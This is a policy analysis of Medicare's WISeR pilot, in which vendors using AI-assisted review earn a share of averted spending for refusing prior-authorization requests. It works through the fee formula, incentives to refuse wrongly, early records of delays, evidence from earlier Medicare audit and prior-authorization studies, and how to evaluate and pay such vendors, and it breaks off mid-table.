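In WISeR, the Medicare pilot, a vendor earns its fee by refusing requests for treatment, and the vendor's staff decide whether to refuse. If they refuse wrongly, a patient may go without care that Medicare should have covered. CMS expected concerns about access to care and added several safeguards. The published rules are detailed enough to work out how much each safeguard costs a vendor that refuses too often.

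### What WISeR is for

WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, and is due to run through 2031. According to CMS's manual for vendors, the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the pilot should reduce "clinically unsupported care" and protect patients while making sure they can still get appropriate services. A refusal can serve this public objective by preventing unsupported care, but it can also undermine it by keeping patients from appropriate services.

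The pilot covers traditional Medicare in six states, with one vendor in each. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists them as Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona). In its first year, WISeR applies to 13 services, by EFF's count. They include steroid injections into the spine, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator and, in some regions, skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* explains that CMS postponed a further service, deep brain stimulation, because Medicare classes it as inpatient care only.

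CMS's invitation to vendors, the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), supports its case for the model with an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. It also cites a much smaller figure from MedPAC, which put traditional Medicare's spending on low-value services at $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022. Medicare as a whole spent $1.03 trillion the following year, so even $5.8 billion is only about 0.6% of that. The two estimates count different things, but MedPAC's is closer to what WISeR reviews. Skin substitutes were an obvious target because Medicare's spending on them had risen steeply.

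Unnecessary treatment can injure people as well as waste money. CMS cites a study that linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. It also cites savings from earlier Medicare reviews, which the next section examines, and an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization, though it calls the evidence for the technology itself "nascent".

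Medicare already had regional contractors that process claims and review some of them. CMS pays those contractors the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. WISeR's vendors instead receive a share of averted spending, so CMS risks little money on software that finds no waste.

### How a request becomes a refusal

CMS calls WISeR voluntary, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that it is voluntary only for the vendors. In the six states, a doctor providing a listed service can ask for prior authorization or treat the patient first and send the bill. If the doctor bills without asking, the regional contractor holds the claim and passes it to the vendor for "pre-payment review". The doctor has 45 days to send the medical records, and Medicare denies the claim if they don't arrive.

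Most of the dispute over WISeR concerns the first route. The vendor checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient. It can approve the request, dismiss it or issue a non-affirmation, WISeR's term for a refusal. The vendor dismisses a request if it can't process it, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing, and earns no fee for a dismissal.

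A licensed clinician must review a request before the vendor refuses it, so software alone can't refuse treatment. However, EFF notes research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. After a refusal, the doctor who made the request can resubmit it as many times as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

The guide also allows a refusal when a request contains "technical errors" or lacks enough information. A missing clinical note can therefore lead to a refusal even if the patient needs the treatment. CMS's short public account, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, describes the fee as payment for refusing requests that don't meet coverage criteria. But the guide's detailed payment conditions don't exclude refusals for technical errors, as long as the request contains the few facts CMS needs to calculate the fee.

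No one can appeal a refused request directly. The doctor first has to provide the treatment anyway, bill Medicare and receive a denial, which is automatic after a refusal. According to DLA Piper, Medicare also denies a list of associated services billed with the refused one, so the clinic may risk more than the price of the main procedure.

### Deriving the fee

The fee for one refused request is

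fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is CMS's estimate of the spending that a refusal averts. CMS calculates the average Medicare payment per visit for the same service, using claims paid in the state over the previous 12 months. The average includes most other items billed for the same day but excludes the patient's share of the cost. If Medicare changes its prices or rules, CMS can temporarily use newer claims.

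The discount removes savings that Medicare was already making. It equals the share of claims for that service in that state that the regional contractor denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on the vendor's score for accuracy and timeliness in that quarter.

Suppose that the benchmark is $10,000 and the contractor used to deny 3% of claims. With a top quality score, the vendor earns

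$10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $2,425

The next table shows the same fee at each level of quality and the number of extra refusals that would make up for the lower rate.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee per refusal | Extra refusals needed to earn the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $2,425.00 | none |
| 60–84% | 95% | $2,303.75 | 5.3% |
| Below 60% | 90% | $2,182.50 | 11.1% |

A vendor with the worst score could thus restore its income by refusing 111 requests for every 100 it refused before. Turning an approval into a refusal takes little extra work if a clinician has already read the file. The multiplier also stops falling at a score of 60%, so a vendor that scores 55% loses nothing more by dropping to 20%. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Those powers matter more than the multiplier, but CMS has to decide to use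 them.

Press reports have given a lower rate than the 25% used here, which comes from the May 2026 edition of the guide. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*, for example, cites EFF as saying that vendors can receive up to 20% of the savings. CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, when it amended its vendor agreements, so the lower figures may describe earlier terms.

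### What counts as a saving

According to a footnote in the guide, nobody knows what a particular doctor would have billed without WISeR. The benchmark is therefore a proxy for averted spending, which is itself a proxy for waste. The formula counts a refused $10,000 procedure as a $10,000 saving, less the discount, even if Medicare then pays for months of painkillers and physical therapy.

The discount may also be too small. Suppose doctors make 1,000 requests and the old contractor would have denied 30 of them. The vendor refuses 100, including the same 30, so WISeR has stopped only 70 payments that Medicare would otherwise have made. But CMS takes 3% off the fee for each refusal, so it pays as if WISeR had stopped 97. To pay only for new savings, CMS would need a 30% discount. The required discount falls as the vendor refuses more requests, to about 8% at 380 refusals.

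Unlike EviCore under its risk contracts, a WISeR vendor earns nothing from a request that a doctor never makes. If every doctor in Ohio learned the coverage rules and sent only justified requests, an honest vendor would earn no fees, even though Medicare might save a great deal.

This discourages vendors from giving doctors the help that CMS requires. Vendors must publish the coverage criteria, offer training and suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request. Good training reduces the number of bad requests, which reduces the vendor's income. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, refusing bad requests and helping doctors are separate tasks, and CMS pays for the first but relies on monitoring for the second.

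### Following 100 refusals

CMS says vendors have a reason to get the first decision right because they receive only one payment per patient for a given service and bear the cost of every resubmission. The strength of that reason depends on the price of the treatment.

Take a request that the vendor knows it should approve, and suppose that each review costs $150, as in the earlier example. If the vendor refuses and the doctor successfully resubmits, the vendor pays for a second review and earns nothing. If the doctor gives up, the vendor keeps the fee. Leaving aside appeals and the quality score, the wrong refusal pays unless the chance of a successful resubmission is above

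fee / (fee + $150)

| Benchmark | Fee | Chance of successful resubmission above which a wrong refusal loses money |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $242.50 | 62% |
| $3,000 | $727.50 | 83% |
| $10,000 | $2,425.00 | 94% |

The cost of repeat reviews discourages the vendor from denying cheap injections. For an expensive implant, the vendor would still make money from denials even if nine out of ten doctors successfully challenged them.

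To see how many fees clawback recovers, suppose that a vendor refuses 100 requests with a $10,000 benchmark. Doctors resubmit and win approval for 30 of them. In ten other cases the doctor provides the treatment and bills Medicare, and eight of those claims succeed on appeal. (These numbers are invented.)

| What happens after the refusal | Cases | Does the vendor keep its fee? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor approves a resubmission | 30 | No |
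| The doctor treats the patient, bills and wins on appeal | 8 | No |
| The doctor treats the patient and bills, but the denial stands | 2 | Yes |
| Nobody ever bills for the treatment | 60 | Yes |

The vendor keeps 62 fees, worth $150,350. Appeals were a weak check on its decisions despite the 80% overturn rate, because they removed only eight fees. If all ten appeals had succeeded, the vendor would have lost two more, about 3% of its income. The 60 unbilled cases can't trigger a clawback because there is no claim to appeal. They may include patients who didn't need the procedure, patients who chose something else and patients who needed it and gave up.

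Few clinics are likely to test a refusal by providing the procedure anyway and billing Medicare. Suppose a procedure costs a clinic $7,000 to provide, Medicare pays $10,000 and the chance of winning an appeal is 80%. The clinic would gain $1,000 on average, before paying for the appeal, but would lose the full $7,000 one time in five. Resubmission costs much less, so it is the more important safeguard. If doctors in the example had won 45 resubmissions instead of 30, with the extra 15 coming from the unbilled cases, the vendor would have kept 47 fees. But resubmission favors patients whose clinics have staff to spare for paperwork.

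The definitions leave other gaps. An approval cancels the vendor's fee only if the same provider resubmitted the request within 120 days. If the doctor resubmits on day 121 and gets approval, the patient gets the treatment and the vendor keeps its fee for the first refusal. The vendor also appears to keep the fee if the patient gets approval through a different doctor, because that doctor's request counts as new. A refusal after 120 days counts as a new initial decision for payment, which seems to allow a second fee, although CMS says there is only one per patient. If a request includes a separately priced add-on service, the vendor can earn two fees from it.

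Clawback works better for pre-payment review, where the patient has already had the treatment and the doctor has already billed, so every denial can go to appeal. CMS can also recover fees from several earlier quarters, usually by subtracting them from the next payment, so the vendor can still lose its fee after a slow appeal.

The final payment for each quarter comes at least 120 days after the quarter ends, to leave time for resubmissions. CMS may advance half of the projected amount about two months after the quarter ends, before the resubmission period has closed and without adjusting for quality. The advance counts toward the final payment, but a vendor short of cash would receive money early for refusals that may later be reversed.

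### Exempting reliable doctors

CMS plans to exempt providers with good records from review, which insurers call gold carding. A provider qualifies by making at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and having at least 90% of them approved. The exemption lasts at least a year. During that time, the vendor earns no fees from the provider's requests and can ask for records on no more than ten claims a year. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that exemptions would begin in Washington on July 6, with the other states following quarter by quarter.

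The 90% threshold may be hard to reach. National Law Review cites early data from Texas in which the vendor initially approved 62% of requests. If every request had that chance of approval and only first decisions counted, a doctor with ten requests would have about a 6% chance of qualifying. Approval rates vary between doctors, so more than 6% should qualify. But the vendor's own decisions determine who qualifies, and each doubtful refusal can keep a doctor under review for longer.

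CMS guards against this in part by letting vendors lower the threshold but not raise it. Whether a vendor loses money by lowering it depends on what the newly exempted doctors do. Suppose a vendor reviews 100 requests at a cost of $150 each and refuses ten. At a $10,000 benchmark, it earns $24,250 in fees, before any reversals, on reviews that cost $15,000. At a $1,000 benchmark, it earns $2,425 and loses over $12,500. Exempting a clinic that mostly gives inexpensive injections would therefore save the vendor money, while exempting a surgeon who implants expensive devices could cost it money. An auditor could check whether exemptions go mainly to providers of inexpensive services.

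### The first months

EFF sued for WISeR's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. The pages show that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF also found a status report listing one request still unanswered after 83 days.

In October EFF released more than 800 further pages, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Hanson describes letters in that release that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

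| Vendor | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter | February 27 | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after joining about a month late |
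| Virtix | March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed the deadlines for a corrective plan. Zyter said that its problems had not affected clinical reviews and that it was meeting its deadlines by February 28. The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the vendors and noticed serious failures within weeks. But most of them concern late or missing paperwork. Only the letter to Virtix raises doubts about the decisions themselves, and it doesn't establish that any particular refusal was wrong.

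In March 2026 feedback about Innovaccer, one doctor described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure for fractured vertebrae. Another doctor had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. Medicare's claims system generates that number after the regional contractor enters the request, and Innovaccer then passes it on, so Innovaccer may not have caused the whole delay.

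The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Hanson reports that procedures the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, and that hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. The sample is small, and hospitals lose revenue when Medicare refuses a procedure, but the results are consistent with CMS's own complaints about lateness. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients elsewhere who called the pilot "horrendous".

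None of these records shows how many refusals were wrong. The 38% refusal rate in the early Texas data is far above the roughly 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022, but those plans review many kinds of care, while CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste. The refusals also include both unnecessary procedures and requests that lacked a document. To separate the two, independent clinicians would have to decide a random sample of the cases again. In June, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

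Neprash and Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the results for the first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, while use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data include patients with other kinds of insurance. If only half of the patients were in traditional Medicare and nothing changed for the rest, a 15% overall fall would mean a 30% fall among those WISeR covers.

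This is good evidence that the pilot changed what doctors did. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the researchers could not tell whether patients needed the care they didn't get. The drop is also weak evidence about the fee, because it includes procedures that doctors stopped requesting, and vendors earn nothing for those.

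### How much the fee explains

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would not be fully working or tested by January. According to EFF, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and said this was "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. Since approvals earn no fee, Innovaccer was proposing to work without pay for a while, which would be hard to explain if vendors simply refused whatever they could.

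The clinician rule helps explain this. A vendor can approve a request without a clinician but needs one for every refusal, so approval is cheaper when the system isn't working. A different rule, such as refusing any request the software couldn't read, would have turned the same technical failure into thousands of denials. The requirement may therefore protect patients even if clinicians seldom disagree with the software.

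The share-of-savings fee doesn't easily explain the backlogs either. A vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, so Genzeon had no direct financial reason to leave 459 cases waiting for letters. Lack of preparation is a better explanation, since CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it. The fee may still have affected how quickly vendors fixed these problems, because slow decisions reduce it by at most 10% unless CMS withholds payment.

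The fee also can't explain the differences between vendors, because all six work under the same formula. Virtix refused more than half of its requests, the Texas vendor initially approved 62%, and Innovaccer planned to approve them all. The mix of services, the quality of doctors' paperwork and the vendors' own methods could all contribute. The shared incentive could still have raised refusals at all six, but comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it. To detect that effect, CMS would need a new vendor or one of the six to do the same reviews for a flat fee.

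The answer will matter more if the pilot grows. EFF found a planning document from June 2025 with ideas for expanding it in later years, including to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Waiting weeks for a back injection is painful, but waiting that long for cancer treatment could shorten a patient's life. The document also lists drugs with no public coverage criteria, so a doctor would struggle to show that a refusal was wrong.

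### Congress and the money

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, issued a decision on the notice CMS had used to launch WISeR. Hanson reports that GAO concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO ruled on procedure and did not assess whether the vendors' reviews were sound.

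Democrats then tried to repeal the pilot. On July 16, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

Opposition in the House has been less partisan. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee first approved a ban on spending for WISeR in September 2025. Congress left the ban out of the spending law signed in February 2026, according to an analysis by the health policy organization KFF, republished in InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. On June 9, the committee tried again, adopting an amendment by voice vote that would bar federal money for WISeR and similar programs that bring prior authorization into traditional Medicare, as Nelson Mullins' *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization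 Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) explains. The bill carrying the amendment stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running.

The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. On December 8, House Republicans published a bill that would fund the government until March 19 but includes few health provisions, while the Senate was pushing for a broader package (Parduhn, 2026, *House short-term funding bill light on healthcare*). Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Unless Congress adds a ban to a spending law or passes a repeal, the vendors can keep reviewing requests and earning fees.

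## Telling waste removed from care withheld

Use of spinal steroid injections fell when WISeR began. The pilot removed waste if the injections patients didn't get would have done nothing for them, but it withheld care if those injections would have relieved pain. Spending falls by the same amount either way, so to judge whether the pilot worked, an evaluator has to find out what happened to the patients who went without.

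### The marginal patient

A marginal patient is someone doctors would have treated under the old rule but don't treat under the new one. If 200 of 1,000 people with severe back pain would have received injections before a review program, and 160 receive them under it, the other 40 are the marginal patients. The program removed waste if losing the injection left them no worse off.

Nobody can list those 40 people, because they are mixed in with 800 others who wouldn't have had an injection anyway. Comparing treated with untreated patients doesn't help, since doctors tend to treat the people in most pain. An evaluator can instead compare all 1,000 with 1,000 similar people in a place without the program, and then divide:

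effect per marginal patient = difference in outcome across the whole group ÷ share of the group that lost treatment

If 10.2% of the first group and 10.0% of the second end up in the hospital, the difference is 0.2 percentage points. Only 4% of the group lost treatment, so the effect is 5 percentage points per marginal patient, or two extra hospital stays among the 40. Harm to one in twenty marginal patients therefore barely changes the average for the whole group.

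The division assumes that the program affects people only by taking treatment away. If the 160 who still get injections have to wait longer, the difference also includes any harm from waiting, and the formula wrongly attributes that harm to the 40.

### Auditors who kept a share

The strongest evidence that a contingent fee can serve a public purpose comes from Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, private firms that earned a share of the payments they reclaimed from hospitals. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024) examined what happened after 2011, when Medicare let these firms challenge hospital stays as unnecessary. Medicare was most concerned about stays of two days or less, which were especially profitable for hospitals because it generally pays a fixed amount per stay, whatever the length.

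Four firms each covered one region of the country. Typically, a firm's algorithm flagged a claim, and a nurse or medical coder then read the records. In 2011, 37% of these manual reviews found an overpayment, 6% found an underpayment, and the rest found nothing.

The firms chose their targets, so heavily audited hospitals may already have differed from others. To get around this, Shi compared 510 hospitals near the borders between regions, where audit rates changed sharply. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.44%, while hospitals within 100 miles of it in Kansas, under a different firm, averaged 5.42%. Shi also predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, because the rate at those hospitals reflects how aggressively the firm audited rather than how the hospital itself behaved.

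A hospital's Medicare admissions were 1.9% lower by 2012, and its short stays 4.6% lower, for each extra percentage point in its 2011 audit rate. The table shows Shi's estimate of the money involved for one hospital by 2015.

| Effect of one extra percentage point of auditing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare's spending on audits | $88,000 |
| Payments Medicare reclaimed and kept | $232,000 |
| Medicare spending deterred | about $1.85 million |
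| Hospital's compliance costs | $455,000 |

Medicare saved about $24 for each dollar it spent, and 89% of the saving came from deterred admissions. These figures assume that Medicare gave back 68% of the reclaimed money to settle appeals. If it had kept all of that money, it would have saved $29 per dollar, with 72% coming from deterred admissions. The estimated effects on admissions and revenue in 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out zero, so the return is less certain than the narrow range of $24 to $29 suggests.

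Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 Medicare saved, or roughly $5 for each public dollar spent on audits. Most of this was a one-time cost. Administrative spending rose by 1.5% in 2011, with no clear increase afterward, and more hospitals installed software that checks a patient's records against insurers' rules. Admissions didn't rebound when Medicare scaled back the audits, although hospitals knew the audits could return. Shi suggests that an agency might do best to audit hard at first, so that hospitals invest in better decisions.

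### Who arrived after midnight

None of this shows whether patients needed the missing admissions. To find out, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred the auditors from challenging a stay as unnecessary if the patient's time in the hospital crossed two midnights, counting from arrival at the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. had to stay 25 hours to cross two midnights, while one who arrived at 1 a.m. had to stay 47. Arriving after midnight therefore raised the risk of an audit for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

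Shi analyzed about 1.25 million visits by Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments within three hours of midnight. After the rule took effect, the chance of admission for after-midnight arrivals fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 42%, relative to before-midnight arrivals. Their chance of being placed under observation, where the hospital monitors a patient without formally admitting them, rose by the same amount. The share who returned to a hospital within 30 days rose by 0.1 points, from about 26%, a change well within the range expected by chance.

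That average alone is weak evidence about the marginal patients. Its margin of error allows for a rise of about 0.5 points, which would be a rise of about 70 percentage points if it all occurred among the 0.7% of patients who lost an admission. Shi's breakdown by severity is more informative. The sickest patients were still admitted and the healthiest had seldom been admitted anyway, so the change mainly affected people in between. In one middle group, the chance of admission fell by 5 percentage points, or a quarter, and return visits still didn't clearly increase. By a rough calculation, the study would have detected a rise well above 25 percentage points among the marginal patients in that group, but it could have missed a smaller one, such as an extra return visit for one in five of them.

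The Florida records also don't include deaths. Shi found no increase in deaths or return visits in a separate analysis of Medicare claims, but calls the result only suggestive because those claims are an unreliable record of emergency visits.

The reassuring conclusion is plausible because the marginal patients stayed in the hospital. Hospitals moved them from admission to observation and sent home the same share of patients as before. In addition, staff who could examine the patient made the decision, and most of the hospitals that cut admissions already had the checking software.

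All four firms earned contingent fees, so Shi compares more auditing with less. These comparisons can't show whether auditors paid a flat fee would have done as well or better.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

A large study of prior authorization examined Medicare's coverage of repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, mostly to dialysis. Medicare pays for these rides only when patients can't safely travel any other way, and auditors had found many that broke this rule. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior approval for the rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, and in January 2016 it added five more states and Washington, D.C. Medicare's regular regional contractors reviewed the requests and didn't receive a share of the savings.

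*Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021) compared these places with 13 similar states from 2012 to 2019. It followed about 1.7 million people with kidney failure, severe pressure ulcers or both, including those for whom no one had requested a ride or whose ambulance company never applied for prior authorization.

Use of the rides fell by 72%, which saved $746 million. The journal version, *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022), reports a 77% fall in spending on the rides. Total Medicare spending on these patients also fell, by about 2%, so hospital bills and other costs didn't cancel out the saving. Deaths didn't change, and emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions fell slightly.

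The worrying results concern dialysis. The share of patients with kidney failure who needed emergency dialysis in an average three-month period rose by 0.5 percentage points, from 2.3%, and the share who received scheduled dialysis fell by 0.8 points, from 54.3%. Among patients with kidney failure but no severe ulcers, emergency dialysis rose by 0.4 points, while 3.2% lost their rides. If lost rides caused the whole increase, about one in eight of the patients who lost a ride needed emergency dialysis as a result.

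Comparing the two groups of states makes that reading less convincing. The dialysis rows below cover only patients with kidney failure.

| Change per patient per quarter | First three states | Later states and D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on repeat rides | −$481 | −$112 |
| Chance of emergency dialysis | +0.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Chance of scheduled dialysis | −0.2 points (could be chance) | −1.5 points |
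| Chance of an unplanned hospital admission | −0.7 points | −1.4 points |

Spending on rides fell four times as much in the first three states, so if lost rides had caused these changes in health care, the changes should be larger there. They are smaller, so something else probably differed between these states and the comparison states.

The same problem weakens the good news about unplanned admissions. They fell by one percentage point overall, though only about 3% of patients lost rides in a given quarter. Losing an ambulance ride is unlikely to have kept a third of those patients out of the hospital, and Asher and colleagues attribute the fall to chance or to other differences between the states. Those factors could also have hidden a harm of similar size from the lost rides.

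The evaluators also surveyed ambulance companies, physicians, and staff at dialysis centers and nursing homes. In the later states, 64% of respondents said that patients had delayed or canceled treatment after a refusal. Ambulance companies were not neutral, since they had lost business, but a survey can pick up individual cases that are lost in an average. In interviews, several patients said they had chosen less safe or less convenient transportation because of cost, such as driving themselves in hazardous conditions or relying on relatives.

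Medicare treated the results as a success. CMS's chief actuary certified in March 2018 that extending the program nationwide would save money, according to the agency's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*. Asher and colleagues expected national savings to resemble those in the states added later, because CMS had picked the first three states for their unusually heavy use of the service.

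### Where review did damage

Evidence of harm is strongest for drugs. AcademyHealth describes a study by Kyle and Keating of Medicare patients who were stable on oral cancer drugs when their plan began to require approval. They got their next refill about 10 days later than similar patients in other plans, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high. For example, if 2% would otherwise have stopped, about 12.5% did. The patients affected were already taking a cancer drug that their doctors had prescribed, so it is hard to call the missed doses waste.

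Requiring a review before covering an opioid addiction treatment may have raised other health spending by more than it saved on drugs. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* estimates that Medicare plans that added a review had 14.7 more hospital admissions a year per plan (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 27.2). Plans that dropped the review had an estimated 5.7 fewer, and their other health spending fell by nearly ten times as much as their drug spending rose. These results combine one estimate linking reviews to prescriptions with another linking prescriptions to hospital use, so an error in either would distort them. Evidence from Medicaid is mixed. AcademyHealth cites one study in which prescriptions rose after states removed the requirement, and a larger study of 23 states that found no substantial overall change.

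The cleanest study design in this field uses Medicare's random assignment of many low-income people to default drug plans, which restrict different drugs. AcademyHealth reports that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that a restriction made people 26.8% less likely to fill a prescription for the drug. Restrictions saved about $96 per person a year and generated about $10 in paperwork costs. But about half of the people diverted from a restricted drug took no drug, and nobody has measured what happened to their health, so it is unclear how far the restrictions removed waste or withheld needed care.

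Reviews of the wider literature are more alarming. *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025) covers 25 studies, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) summarizes the findings as delays, preventable hospital stays and, in cancer care, lower rates of disease-free survival. The review was designed to collect evidence of harm, so it can't show how often prior authorization does no harm. A second review, *From Delays to Deterioration* (2026), reaches similar conclusions and warns of selection bias. For example, if insurers require prior authorization mainly for expensive drugs for serious illnesses, patients subject to it will do worse than others even when it has no effect on their health.

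Prior authorization places a large burden on doctors, but estimates of its size are rough. AcademyHealth cites one survey that put the time providers spend on it at the equivalent of more than 100,000 full-time nurses a year. In another, by the American Medical Association, physicians reported an average of 39 requests a week, which took 13 hours of their own and their staff's time. Doctors who oppose a policy may overstate its burden on them. Shi avoided this problem by taking hospitals' administrative costs from the financial reports they file with Medicare.

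### What carries over to AI review

The hospital audits are older than WISeR but worked much like it. An algorithm picked the claims, a person made the decision, and the firm earned a share of the money. The most important differences are in how a mistake affects the patient.

| | Hospital audits | Ambulance reviews | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After Medicare has paid | Usually before the rides | Usually before the treatment |
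| Likely alternative for the patient | Observation in the same hospital | A taxi, van or relative's car | Another treatment, or none |
| Who bears a wrong refusal first | The hospital | The patient or ambulance company | The patient |
| Reviewer's pay | Share of money reclaimed | No share of savings | Share of spending averted |

Most of the savings from the audits came from changing what hospitals did for later patients, so timing matters less than it might seem. But the hospitals chose which admissions to give up, and could weigh a patient's condition against the risk of losing money. In prior authorization, the reviewer decides from a file. Doctors still choose which requests to send, but some will hold back because their clinic has nobody to do the paperwork, a reason unrelated to how much the patient needs treatment.

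The type of service matters more. Hospital audits and ambulance reviews both targeted documented overuse where patients had a tolerable alternative. Some of WISeR's services fit that description, including skin substitutes. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and AcademyHealth reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted them, spent about 93% less on them for clinically similar patients. Good results for skin substitutes would be weak evidence about implanted nerve stimulators, which doctors may try after other treatments have failed. If an evaluation pools all of WISeR's services, savings on skin substitutes could hide harm to patients denied nerve stimulators.

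Return visits within 30 days are also the wrong outcome to measure for much of this care. A missed heart problem may bring someone back to the hospital within days, but a person with untreated back pain is more likely to stay at home, sleep badly, take more painkillers and perhaps stop working.

### What an evaluator of a current system would need

An evaluation has to start before the system does and include comparison areas where use of the service was following the same trend. The agency should identify patients by their illness, as the ambulance study did, and follow all of them, because a study that tracks only requests will miss everyone whose doctor decided not to submit one. WISeR has comparison states and a six-year evaluation. AcademyHealth points out that this is more than other recent prior authorization reforms have.

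An evaluator who relies only on comparison areas needs very many patients to detect rare harm. In the back-pain example, detecting the rise in hospital stays from 10.0% to 10.2% with 80% probability would take about 350,000 patients in each group, and more if local conditions also affect the results. If the harm affected one marginal patient in 100 instead of one in 20, the evaluator would need 25 times as many.

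An agency can measure the effect of refusals more precisely by approving a small random share of requests without review. Suppose that reviewers finally refuse 30% of the rest, and that refusal sends one in 20 of those patients to the hospital. The two groups' hospitalization rates would differ by 1.5 percentage points, and about 6,300 requests in each group would be enough to detect the difference. No one loses treatment for the sake of the study, although Medicare pays for some waste and the vendor gives up some fees. This method misses patients whose doctors never submitted a request, so it can't replace the comparison areas.

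If an AI system approves high-scoring requests automatically, as EviCore's does, an evaluator can also compare patients just above and just below the approval threshold. These patients should be nearly identical, so a difference in their later health would be due to the review. Alpert and Sun (2025) make a similar comparison among children on either side of an age limit that some Medicaid plans in Pennsylvania use to decide which children need approval for certain drugs, with plans that lack the limit as a check. The contract has to require the vendor to keep every score and record every change to the threshold or the model. Otherwise, the evaluator may average the results of several different systems without knowing it.

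The agency should publish the list of main outcomes it will measure before it sees any results. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change by luck, and an agency that wants good news could report that one. For WISeR's services, the list could include pain and physical function, opioid prescriptions, emergency visits, later surgery and death, along with total spending and clinics' paperwork costs. Claims data don't record pain or function, so someone has to survey a sample of patients before the program starts and again afterward.

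The agency should also state in advance the smallest harm it considers unacceptable, and report whether the study could have detected it. A finding of "no significant increase in hospital stays" is reassuring only if the margin of error, divided by the share of patients who lost treatment, is small enough to rule out a harm of that size.

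## Writing a contract that pays for the purpose

A good evaluation takes years, but a vendor responds to the incentives in its fee from the first day, so the agency has to think those incentives through before it signs the contract.

### Five ways to pay

| Form of payment | What it rewards | What it neglects | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee for the whole job | Cutting costs | Quality that nobody measures | The work is predictable and easy to check |
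| Reimbursed costs | Putting time into the work | Economy and speed | Nobody knows yet how much work there will be |
| Fee per review, whatever the result | Finishing many reviews | The time each case needs | The agency chooses the cases and rechecks a sample |
| Share of savings | Refusing payment, rightly or wrongly | Patients who needed the care | Mistakes come to light and are easy to reverse |
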